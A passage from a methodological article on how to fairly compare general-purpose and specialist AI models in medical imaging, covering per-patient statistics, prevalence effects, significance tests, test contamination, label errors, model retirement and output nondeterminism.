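A child's images aren't independent, because they show the same wrist from different angles, and a growth plate that looks like a crack in one view may look like one in the other. If GPT-4o had always given the same answer for all of a child's images, its specificity per image would also be 14%. The true per-image value is probably between 14% and 43%.

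The rule helps explain why GPT-4o's specificity was so low, but it doesn't explain the balanced accuracy of 50%. Tossing a fair coin for each image gives a balanced accuracy of 50% whenever ill and healthy patients have the same number of images each. If ill patients have three images each and healthy patients have two, the coin gets a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 25%, for a balanced accuracy of 56%. Researchers should therefore report the number of images per patient in each group.

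Haupt and colleagues applied the rule to all four models, but only the classifier has a threshold that its developers could raise to offset the extra false alarms.

The effect is even larger for CT scans. For each finding, Erickson and Salehi took the highest probability from about 48 slices. Qwen3.8-27B then answered "yes" to 88% of the questions, though only 17% of the findings were present. If the slices were independent, a "yes" on about 4% of them would be enough to produce that 88%. Neighbouring slices look alike, so the actual share must have been higher. Taking the highest probability isn't the only cause, since the same model answered "yes" to 65% of questions about tubes and lines on single chest X-rays, when "yes" was correct for only 13%.

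Averaging over slices has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a problem visible on only a few. Erickson and Salehi averaged over slices when they asked how much a patient's movement had degraded a brain MRI. Three of the five models rated at least 99% of the scans as having little or no damage from movement, although 70% had moderate or severe damage.

### From a balanced test set to a clinic

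Half of the children in the wrist study had a fracture, which is convenient for comparing models but unlike most clinics. Someone who gets a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are right. It depends on the prevalence $p$, the share of patients who are ill:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot p}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

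The table applies this to 1,000 children, first with the study's mix and then for a clinic where 10% have a fracture.

| Model | Prevalence | Children flagged | Of these, with a fracture | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 50% | 427 | 374 | 88% |
| Classifier | 10% | 170 | 75 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 855 | 427 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 856 | 85 | 10% |

In the clinic, more than half of the classifier's "yes" answers are wrong, but 97% of its "no" answers are right, up from 78%. GPT-4o's PPV equals the prevalence in both settings, so its "yes" adds no information. These figures hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not, since a clinic sees a different mix of fractures and children with casts.

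Calibration changes with prevalence too. If a score of 90% corresponds to a 90% chance of a fracture when half of the children have one, the same score corresponds to only a 50% chance in a clinic where 10% do.

Prevalence also affects which of two operating points is better. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a blocked artery, the ECG study's results imply that Queen of Hearts would find 96 of the blockages and raise 300 false alarms, while ChatGPT 5.2 would find 54 and raise 75. Queen of Hearts would therefore raise about five extra false alarms for each extra blockage it found. That seems acceptable for a heart attack, but it might not be for a harmless skin condition. The specificities come from only 12 ECGs, so these numbers are rough.

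### Could the difference be chance?

GPT-6 Astra's 87.5% on contours in the alignment study has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the 104 cases are independent:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.875 \times 0.125}{104}} \approx 0.064$$

But the cases came from only 29 people. If a model tends to get all of a person's cases right or all of them wrong, each extra case from that person adds less information than a case from someone new. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between results on the same person's cases, the margin would be about 8 points. If the model always got either all of a person's cases right or all of them wrong, the margin would be about 12 points.

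The standard solution is to resample by patient. A program randomly draws as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement, and keeps each patient's images together. It then recomputes the score, and repeats the whole process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. Haupt and colleagues did this for the wrists with 2,000 repetitions. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-5.4, keeps all the questions about a scanning study together in the same way.

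Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues seem to have resampled single images instead. One of their sources has 3,064 images from 233 patients, about 13 per patient, so their intervals are probably too narrow. Repeated runs cause a similar problem, because reading 36 ECGs five times each doesn't produce 180 independent observations. Akar and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by reducing the five readings to one decision per ECG.

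**Paired tests.** When two models judge the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right can show which is better. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 images right and model B gets 72. These disagreements could split 8 to 0, if A is right on every image B gets right, or 24 to 16, if each model is right on some images the other gets wrong. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if each disagreement were a coin toss. This p-value is 0.008 for the first split and 0.27 for the second, although the two models' accuracies are the same in both cases.

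In the ECG study, Queen of Hearts found significantly more of the blocked arteries than ChatGPT 5.2 (p = 0.006, which fits 11 found only by Queen of Hearts and 1 found only by ChatGPT). Its accuracy was also higher, at 86.1% against 66.7%, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.14), partly because Queen of Hearts raised more false alarms. The DeLong test, which compares two AUROCs from the same cases, gave p = 0.09.

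Cochran's Q test extends the idea to several models. In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, five models answered the same 106 radiology exam questions, with accuracies from 65.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. This 11-point spread was not significant (p = 0.28).

Comparing two confidence intervals by eye is less reliable than testing the difference directly. Haupt and colleagues ran no formal tests but pointed out that the classifier's intervals didn't overlap with the others, which is convincing for a gap of about 30 points. But overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. On Erickson and Salehi's chest CTs, the AUROC was 0.732 for Gemma 4 31B (0.692 to 0.767) and 0.668 for Qwen3.8-27B (0.623 to 0.706). These intervals overlap, but resampling the same patients for both models gave an interval of 0.023 to 0.104 for the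 difference of 0.064, which excludes zero.

**Many comparisons.** Erickson and Salehi compared six pairs of models on seven tasks, a total of 42 comparisons, and state that they did not correct for multiple testing. If no real differences existed, about two of the 42 would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold here to about 0.0012. Clef's lead over Qwen3.8-27B on the chest CTs would easily meet this threshold, but Gemma's lead would narrowly miss it, with a p-value of roughly 0.002, judging from its interval.

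A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. On chest CT reports, Clef's AUROC was 0.002 lower than Qwen3.8-27B's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

**How many images are enough?** Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the images. A study then needs about 155 independent images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference in accuracy, and about 625 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

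## Which specialist, and on whose test images

Even a large and statistically solid gap only shows how a general-purpose model compares with one particular specialist on one particular set of images. Papers often refer to "specialist performance" as if there were only one kind of specialist, but the opponent can be any of these:

- a simple classifier that any laboratory can train, such as the Inception v3 network in the wrist study
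- the best published model for the task
- a commercial product that a regulator has cleared for a stated medical use
- a medical multimodal model, such as MedGemma.

If a general-purpose model loses to a simple classifier, it would lose to a better specialist by more. A draw is harder to interpret. In *LLM is Not All You Need*, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 78 of 160 chest images right on a five-class task, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, got 77. Both models classified the same test images, which is fair. But the researchers left ResNet-50's existing layers fixed and trained only a new final part, on 560 images. Although its 48% accuracy beats the 20% expected from guessing, a network trained in full on more images would probably do better, so the draw is weak evidence of how Gemini compares with stronger classifiers.

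The fine-tuned Gemma 3 in the same paper probably did so badly because it made only one pass through the training images. On a separate task with written diabetes records, training a smaller Gemma for ten passes instead of one raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 83.5%.

To show that general-purpose models have caught up with specialists, researchers need to test them against the best published specialist model. A hospital deciding what to buy needs a test against a commercial product, using the manufacturer's threshold. The ECG study by Akar and colleagues is a small example of a comparison with a commercial product, Queen of Hearts.

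### Four medical tasks, four kinds of opponent

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models with reference models on 55 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks use everyday images, but four of the 34 abilities tested are medical.

| Task and measure | Reference model | Reference score | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five |
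|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical understanding (accuracy) | GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model | 81.5 | 86.0 | 79.7 |
| 2D grounding (average precision of boxes) | RadVLM, a multimodal model for chest X-rays | 81.8 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
| 3D grounding (average overlap) | M3D-LaMed, a medical multimodal model from 2024 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 46.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology (F1 averaged over classes) | HoVer-NeXt, a network for cell nuclei | 57.1 | 23.8 | 23.1 |

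Rasheed and colleagues list all four reference models under the heading "Specialist Model" and write that several general-purpose models approach or exceed specialist performance in medical understanding. The reference model for medical understanding was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is itself a general-purpose model, so the 4.5-point lead measures progress between two OpenAI models. A note under their main table explains that a reference can be an earlier general-purpose model, but a reader who sees only the conclusion would think the comparison was with a medical specialist model.

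GPT-5.6 Sol was still a strong model to compare against. In *Sage-Med* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested dozens of models on two sets of college-level medical questions with figures. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 86.2%, while no existing medical multimodal model exceeded 57.2%. If Rasheed and colleagues had used one of those medical models as the reference, GPT-6 Astra's lead would probably have been much larger.

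The specialist in the 3D comparison, M3D-LaMed, uses an old language model, Llama 2 from 2023, but it still beat all the general-purpose models except GPT-6 Astra. A current network trained only to outline organs on CT would probably be harder to beat.

In pathology, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points below HoVer-NeXt. The general-purpose models could often find a nucleus and trace its outline, but were poor at classifying it by type. HoVer-NeXt was 25 points below the human score of 82.0, so even a specialist model can fall far short of human performance.

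Rasheed and colleagues also tested whether reasoning and tools narrow the gaps. Higher reasoning settings cost up to 13 times as much as the low setting, sometimes for only a small gain. Tools added 4% to 20% to the cost and improved performance on tasks including 2D medical grounding.

Some of these tools are specialist models themselves. For example, a segmentation model can mark each object in a picture so that the general-purpose model can count them. A good result then reflects the work of both models. To measure each model's contribution, researchers would have to test the general-purpose model alone, the specialist alone and the two together.

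### Borrowed scores

Running a specialist takes work, so researchers sometimes copy its score from another paper. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 zero-shot on several mammogram collections. On malignancy questions from EMBED, a large American collection, GPT-5's accuracy was 52.8%. They compare this with 82.3% for the specialist Mammo-CLIP, a figure they describe as a result on EMBED.

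Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reported the 82.3% figure in *Mammo-CLIP*, using 949 patients from databases other than EMBED. The paper mentions EMBED only in its introduction, as an example of a large database. The figure comes from five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the patients, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every patient has been in a test. Two people, including the corresponding author, worked on both *Mammo-CLIP* and the paper that misattributes its figure to EMBED, so familiarity with the source doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

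The two tests also differed in ways that favoured Mammo-CLIP:

- **Views.** Mammo-CLIP received four mammograms per patient, two of each breast. With only two of the four, its accuracy fell to 76.1% or 78.8%, depending on which view it received. The sample EMBED question that Florea and colleagues print has a single image.
- **Choice of model version.** During training, Chen and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy on the held-out fifth, which was also the fifth they reported. This makes the score somewhat too high, like choosing a prompt on the test images.
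- **Patients.** Of the 479 patients without cancer, 349 had mammograms that radiologists considered normal or harmless, so they had no biopsy. Telling a normal breast from one with cancer is easier than telling a suspicious but harmless lump from cancer.

Florea and colleagues advise caution because the specialist models were trained and tested differently. GPT-5 may well be worse than a good mammography specialist, and if its malignancy questions had two options, its score of 52.8% would be little better than guessing. But the two scores come from different tests, so nobody has measured the 30-point gap they suggest.

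Chen and colleagues' own comparison was fairer, because they retrained seven other models on the same patients, with the same images and largely the same settings. The best of these had an accuracy of 77.9%, 4.4 points below Mammo-CLIP's.

Researchers who cannot rerun a specialist model should at least check the original paper and state which patients, views and measure the borrowed score is based on. Some of the reference scores in the survey by Rasheed and colleagues are also borrowed from earlier work.

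### What medical training adds

Prottasha and Rafi use "Zero-shot" in their study's title, although they had fine-tuned MedGemma for each task. Chen and colleagues similarly use the term for a test of Mammo-CLIP on 354 women, after fine-tuning it to recognise cancer in the other 949 patients.

Prottasha and Rafi call MedGemma's average accuracy of 80% modest, but they trained no image classifier for comparison. Comparing the models with a constant answer would also have been useful. In their pneumonia test, 427 of the 585 children had pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would score 73.0%. MedGemma scored higher than that, at 81.7%, but GPT-4o scored lower, at 69.9%.

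To isolate the effect of medical training more cleanly, researchers can compare a medical model with the general-purpose model its developers started from. The two have the same design and size and differ mainly in the further training.

Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, compared Gemma 3 with MedGemma. They turned 1,089 published case reports into conversations that reveal the patient's history, test results and images step by step. Two language models scored each final diagnosis from 0 (wrong) to 2 (completely correct).

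| Model size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemma 3, completely correct | MedGemma, completely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.435 | 0.485 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.591 | 0.606 | 5.8% | 6.6% |

Medical training helped the small model a little and the large one hardly at all. The larger Gemma 3 beat the smaller one by 0.156, three times what the small model gained from medical training. GPT-5 scored 1.140, with 33.9% of its diagnoses completely correct. But these cases rely heavily on text, and medical training can help much more with a purely visual task, such as grading the retinal photographs described earlier.

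*Sage-Med* supplies another matched pair. Its developers continued training Intern-S2-Preview, a multimodal model for science, on medical data. The average score on 31 public benchmarks with images rose from 52.2% to 58.3%. On 15 benchmarks that each cover one type of image or part of the body, it rose from 51.6% to 59.8%, while on eight text benchmarks it rose only from 87.4% to 89.6%. The training therefore mostly improved how the model handled images. The developers tested their own model, but they trained it on an unusually large amount of data, with 83.8 million records in the first stage alone.

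Results can look very different when the specialist and the general-purpose model don't share a base model. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, report that medical models do worse than general-purpose models of the same size. In one of their two pairs, MedGemma 4B scored 27.0% and Qwen3-VL 4B scored 64.2%. MedGemma is based on Gemma, so this gap also includes any difference between Gemma and Qwen.

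Three quarters of the questions contain a trap, such as a false claim about the image or a picture of the wrong type. On the ordinary questions, Qwen's lead over MedGemma shrinks from 37 points to 14, with Qwen at 64.8% and MedGemma at 51.2%. MedGemma's main weakness in this test was accepting false premises.

Comparing whole groups of models raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Sage-Med*, 22 existing medical multimodal models did worse on average than 29 general-purpose ones on 43 of 45 public benchmarks, so a model labeled medical isn't necessarily a strong specialist to compare against. The result doesn't show that medical training does harm, because the groups also differ in size, age and starting model. Developers keep releasing better general-purpose models, and a medical model built on last year's version can quickly fall behind.

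### Home advantage

A specialist usually trains on images from one or a few hospitals. If the test images come from the same places, it already knows the scanners, the way staff position patients and the typical mix of diseases. An external test set uses images from hospitals or scanners that supplied no training images. Here is an invented example of how much this can matter:

| Test images from | Specialist | General-purpose model |
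|---|---|---|
| The specialist's training hospital | 90% | 84% |
| Another hospital | 79% | 82% |

The specialist beats the general-purpose model by 6 points at the hospital where it was trained but loses by 3 at the second hospital. Some of the specialist's 11-point drop may be due to the second hospital's patients being harder to diagnose, rather than to unfamiliar images. The general-purpose model dropped 2 points on the same patients. If that drop reflects the extra difficulty, about 9 points of the specialist's score at the first hospital came from familiarity. Testing both models at both hospitals is therefore more informative than testing only the specialist at the second.

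The result on the first hospital's own images is still the relevant one for that hospital, as long as its scanners and patients stay the same. Applying that result to other hospitals is a mistake.

Test images can be close to the training images in several ways, and they are closest when both sets include the same patients. Prottasha and Rafi avoided this for five of their six diseases, but not for the heart tracings. They cut each ECG into 12 pictures and divided the pictures between training and testing. If they did so at random, with 70% for training, the chance that a test picture had none of the other 11 pictures from its ECG in the training set is $0.3^{11}$, or about two in a million. MedGemma had therefore almost certainly trained on part of nearly every ECG in its test. Prottasha and Rafi warn that this may have raised its score.

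A weaker form of home advantage remains when the patients are new but the hospital is the same, as in the wrist study. A test set described as external can also contain images very similar to those the model was trained on. Mammo-CLIP's AUROC was 0.837 on the set of 354 women that Chen and colleagues call external, compared with 0.836 in cross-validation. But all the mammograms in both sets came from the same type of machine, the Hologic Selenia. The result is therefore good evidence that the model works on new patients, but weaker evidence that it would work on images from another manufacturer's machine.

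Multimodal models can do better on benchmarks that resemble their training data, just as they can on images from a familiar hospital. *Sage-Med* includes results for Lingshu and ClinFusion, two families of medical models from Alibaba. On three well-known sets of radiology and pathology questions, they scored 14.8 points above the average of all models. On the 15 more specialised benchmarks, their lead was only 4.5 points. *Sage-Med* suggests that this reflects their training data, which probably included many questions like those in the three well-known sets.

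The result of their own model, Sage-Med, on a benchmark of liver lesions in ultrasound images raises the same suspicion. Sage-Med scored 99.8%, and the next best model scored 72.8%. Sage-Med learned from more than 200 public datasets, so training on images from the same source as the benchmark would be a simple explanation for the gap.

### Test images that a model has already seen

General-purpose models are rarely trained on images from just one hospital, but they learn from huge amounts of internet material, which may include public test sets. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination. It may help a model only a little if the images appear without their labels, but a model trained on both together can memorise the answers.

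If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and it has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test images, its expected score is

$$a + c\,(1-a)$$

A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 73% if it had memorised 10% of the answers and 79% if it had memorised 30%, increases large enough to reverse many of the results in this field.

Published case reports are especially risky because the image and the diagnosis appear in the same article. Yang and colleagues took their cases from PubMed Central, a free online archive of medical papers, so any of the 15 models they tested may have been trained on the answers. But the best model gave a completely correct diagnosis in only about a third of cases, so memorising can't have been very effective, though it could still have affected the ranking.

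Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting new cases or withholding the answers. Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) did both for pathology in *DALPHIN*. They collected 300 cases from six centres in six countries, with 1,236 images of tissue samples and 130 diagnoses. The images and questions are public, but the answers stay on a server that scores submissions. Keeping the images private as well would have been safer, but companies such as OpenAI and Google don't release their models for others to run on a closed server.

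Repeated submissions can gradually reveal information about a test set's answers, even when those answers are hidden. Someone who submits 20 versions of a model and reports the best one is using the test set to choose the model.

Lems and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with PathChat+, a multimodal model for pathology. The verdict depended on the question:

| Task | Result on all cases |
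|---|---|
| Recognise the organ or tissue | PathChat+ first, Gemini close behind, GPT-5 far behind |
| Decide whether there is a tumour | PathChat+ first |
| Decide whether a tumour is benign or malignant | PathChat+ first |
| Name the diagnosis | PathChat+ first, then Gemini |
| Multiple-choice questions | No significant difference (74.3% to 77.7%) |
| Other questions with free-text answers | Gemini first on most measures |

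GPT-5 classified 33.5% of the malignant tumours as benign, compared with 10.8% for PathChat+ and 8.9% for Gemini. Gemini's lead on the last task may be partly due to its shorter answers, because the scoring compared the wording and meaning of each answer with a short reference answer. The median answer was 39 characters long for Gemini and 81 for PathChat+.

Thirty-one pathologists also answered the questions for some of the cases. On 115 cases, the difference from experts in the relevant specialty was not significant on four of the six tasks for PathChat+, two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. With so few cases, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models were as good as the experts.

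Private hospital images are another option. *Sage-Med* uses 13 private test sets from 14 hospitals and other institutions, on which Sage-Med averaged 57.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol 51.2%. On public benchmarks, Sage-Med was ahead on general image understanding (80.1% to 76.8%) and report writing, but far behind on college-level questions with figures (69.5% to 86.2%). GPT-6.2 Sol may owe some of its better public results to having seen those questions in training. Some of Sage-Med's lead on the private sets could also come from its training data, which included more than 100 private sources, some possibly from the same hospitals as the tests. A private test set is fair to both models only if its images come from institutions that did not supply the specialist's training data.

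### When the reference label is wrong

Many large collections of chest X-rays, such as the one used to train CheXNet, have labels that software extracted from radiology reports. The software can misread a phrase such as "pneumonia cannot be excluded". A radiologist may also leave out an old, unchanged finding, which the software then records as absent.

Random errors in the labels mostly shrink the gap between two models. If 10% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model still scores higher.

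Systematic errors are worse, because a specialist can learn them. Suppose the software mislabels 100 of 1,000 test radiographs. A general-purpose model is right on 90% of the radiographs, whether or not the label is correct. A specialist trained on the same software's labels is also right on 90% of the correctly labelled radiographs, but repeats the software's mistake on 60 of the 100 mislabelled ones.

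| | Specialist | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label, 900 correct labels | 810 | 810 |
| Matches the label, 100 wrong labels | 60 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy | 87% | 82% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 90% |

The specialist scores 5 points higher on the test, although the general-purpose model is 5 points better at diagnosis. An external test set doesn't solve this problem if the same software labelled it.

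Having radiologists relabel the test images would solve most of the problem. The training labels can stay as they are, so perhaps only a few hundred images need new labels. Several radiologists should read each image, because a single reader also makes mistakes, such as the inaccurate boxes in the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues.

A biopsy is a stronger reference than an opinion, but usually only patients with a suspicious finding have a biopsy. Chen and colleagues state that a biopsy confirmed every case in their main set, but by their own description, this can't be true of the 349 women whom radiologists had judged to be normal or to have a harmless finding. If a radiologist missed a cancer in one of these women, a model that found it would be marked wrong.

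The reference label can also be based on information that isn't in the image. In *DALPHIN*, the pathologist who supplied a case knew the patient's history and had the whole slide and any further test results, while the models received only selected areas and a small overview. Lems and colleagues therefore accepted only cases with a typical appearance under standard stains. This makes the labels fairer but leaves out many of the difficult cases a hospital might want help with.

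A second pathologist reviewed all the cases. Some reference answers named only one organ or tissue when others were also visible, such as fat in a breast sample, so the reviewer added the missing ones. Without this check, a model could have lost marks for a correct answer.

### The evidence by task

The table brings together results from this section and earlier ones, with the kind of opponent and the main reason for doubt.

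| Task | Result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Marking findings on chest X-rays | RadVLM 81.8, GPT-6 Astra 61.5 | RadVLM may have trained on similar images |
| Finding liver lesions on CT | Fine-tuned multimodal model 79%, best general-purpose model 36% | The general-purpose models received only eight slices |
| Locating structures on 3D scans | GPT-6 Astra 73.9, M3D-LaMed 59.4 | The opponent dates from 2024 |
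| Naming types of cell nuclei | HoVer-NeXt 57.1, GPT-6 Astra 23.8 | One benchmark |
| Diagnosing tissue samples | PathChat+ ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | The general-purpose models date from 2025 |
| Benign or malignant skin lesions | Small convolutional network 82.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.9% | Training and test images from one collection |
| Naming skin conditions | Gemini 3 Pro 84.0%, MedGemma 1.5 73.5% | No dedicated skin classifier |
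| Grading diabetic eye disease | MedGemma 1.5 76.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 63.4% | MedGemma trained on images from the same source |
| Classifying breast lesions on mammograms | Fine-tuned MedGemma 81.1%, GPT-4o 70.5% | Only MedGemma was fine-tuned, and GPT-4o dates from 2024 |

The two skin results, which seem to conflict, come from comparisons with different kinds of model. One was a classifier trained to answer a single yes-or-no question, and the other was a medical multimodal model that covers many kinds of image. Neither row shows whether a specialist would beat Gemini 3 Pro on skin conditions.

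The evidence for specialists is strongest where the answer depends on an exact location or a fine visual distinction, such as the type of a nucleus. GPT-6 Astra trails specialists by a wide margin on two such tasks, so the age of the general-purpose models doesn't explain the gap on those tasks. General-purpose models do best on questions that combine an image with a lot of medical knowledge, where medical multimodal models are usually the only specialists that can compete. For skin, eyes and mammograms, the general-purpose models in the table are at least a year old, and testing current ones could easily change the result.

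## Whether anyone can repeat the comparison

A hospital that wants to know how a current model would do on the wrist radiographs has to repeat the study by Haupt and colleagues with that model. Nobody can repeat the study with all of the original models, because two were retired before the article appeared on 17 June 2026. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro on 29 September 2025, around the time the tests ended, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives 28 October 2025 as the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI will shut down the tested version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

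A classifier can last much longer, because its owners can store the weights and the code that runs them. Haupt and colleagues describe theirs in enough detail for another laboratory to train a similar one. They also trained it five times with different random seeds and got consistent results. But they link neither the code nor the weights, and they offer their processed evaluation files only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the original classifier either.

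### Snapshots and retirement

A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model that a provider serves through a programming interface. "GPT-4o" refers to a family of at least three snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, warn that a website advertising GPT-4o may run any of them without notice. Haupt and colleagues used the general names in their requests but reported which snapshots produced the responses.

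A script that uses a general name can keep working after the model behind it changes. In January 2026, Google switched the name "gemini-pro-latest" to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In October, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. Anyone who reran a test of Gemini 3.7 Flash in November would have got plausible answers from a different model. An error message would be safer, and requests for retired models on Google's cloud platform typically produce one, according to its *model versions* page.

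The providers' retirement policies differ:

| Provider | Notice before shutdown | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes two weeks for previews | Standard requests fail, but some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights |
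| Google (Gemini interface) | Varies, from 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to over three months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Some requests go to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to shut down models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It announced the shutdown of the GPT-4o snapshot used in the wrist study only three months ahead and gave no reason in its list of shutdowns.

A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is retired, so the version of GPT-4o that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on thyroid images should also stop working in January 2027. Other researchers can't easily make a new one, because OpenAI has closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January.

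Independent researchers can lose access to a model before the original researchers do. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. A team that had tested these models could then repeat its own test, but a team that had never used them could not, even though its check would be more convincing.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models available again. Its retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, so a model may stay available longer on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

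### Chat websites and programming interfaces

Chat websites make tests harder to repeat. According to Park and colleagues, these sites usually give users little or no control over settings, and may add hidden instructions or memories of earlier sessions. Earlier messages in a chat also influence later answers. If a researcher uploads radiographs to one chat and the first ten all show fractures, the model may be more likely to report a fracture in the eleventh. A programming interface treats each request separately unless the researcher includes earlier messages.

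Park and colleagues therefore consider chat websites generally unsuitable for measuring accuracy, unless the task is itself a conversation. That is sensible for comparing models, but a study of what parents get when they upload an X-ray has to use the website or app that parents use. Researchers can still start a new chat for each image, turn off memory where possible and record the date.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

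A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours high scores. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "yes" has a score of 2.0 and "no" has 1.6, and no other token has a realistic chance. The model answers "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At a temperature of 1, five runs on the same image would all give the same answer only 9% of the time. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score. In theory, the answer should always be the same.

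In practice, a model's output for the same input can vary, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

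The rounding differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. All later text then follows from a different token, so long answers are more vulnerable. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a one-token answer would almost never change, but a 3,000-token chain of reasoning would have a 26% chance of at least one change, though the final diagnosis might still be the same.

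*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that fixing the random seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable, isn't always enough either. At temperature 0 the model makes no random choices, but rounding can still change its output.

Whoever runs the server can stop batching from changing a model's outputs by using the same order of additions for every batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model this way, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. Researchers can do this with models they run themselves, but not with GPT, Gemini or Claude.

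Downloadable models can also give different answers in different software. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the component that computes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to each other, and 39% to 55% of the outputs changed. Verma also cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on maths problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running it. Part of that difference came from default settings that users could correct.

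Variation of this kind is very unlikely to overturn the wrist result. If a rerun changed a model's answer for 20 of the 1,000 children, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, the model's accuracy would usually move by less than one point. The classifier led by more than 27 points. But a one-point lead between two general-purpose models could easily disappear.

Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its interface. The wrist study set the temperature to 0, so its requests would produce an error on any recent Claude model. Researchers can still repeat each question several times and report how much the score varies. Haupt and colleagues report no repeated runs for the general-purpose models.

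### What 246 radiology studies reported

Suh and colleagues, whose figures on prompts were cited earlier, also counted how many studies reported the other details needed to rerun them. Their review covered 246 studies published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024.

| Reported detail | All studies | Before 25 July 2024 | From 25 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
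| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Whether they used a programming interface | 25.2% | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

The review's text gives 13.8% for the last row, but the counts in its table support 16.7%. Many of the studies used only text. Of the 109 that tested models on radiology cases, 55 gave them images.

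The table divides studies at the date TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models, came out. Reporting didn't improve afterwards. The share of studies that reported their full prompts fell by 21 percentage points, the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison can't show that the checklists failed.

The main problem is timing, because the second period lasted only five months and Suh and colleagues sorted studies by publication date. If the studies from that period, like the wrist study, took about nine months to go from the end of testing to publication, all of them had finished testing before the checklist existed. Their authors could still have added a version number or prompt during revision, but they could not have recovered an access date or raw output they never saved. MI-CLEAR-LLM, the other checklist in the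 review, came out on 12 September 2024, so some studies in the "after" group appeared before it.

The review also doesn't separate authors who used a checklist from those who didn't. The fall in full reporting of prompts could reflect a change in the kinds of study or journal, and the share of studies that reported only some of their prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. Suh and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem. The review is good evidence that reporting was poor through 2024, but measuring the checklists' effect would require studies that began after the checklists came out.

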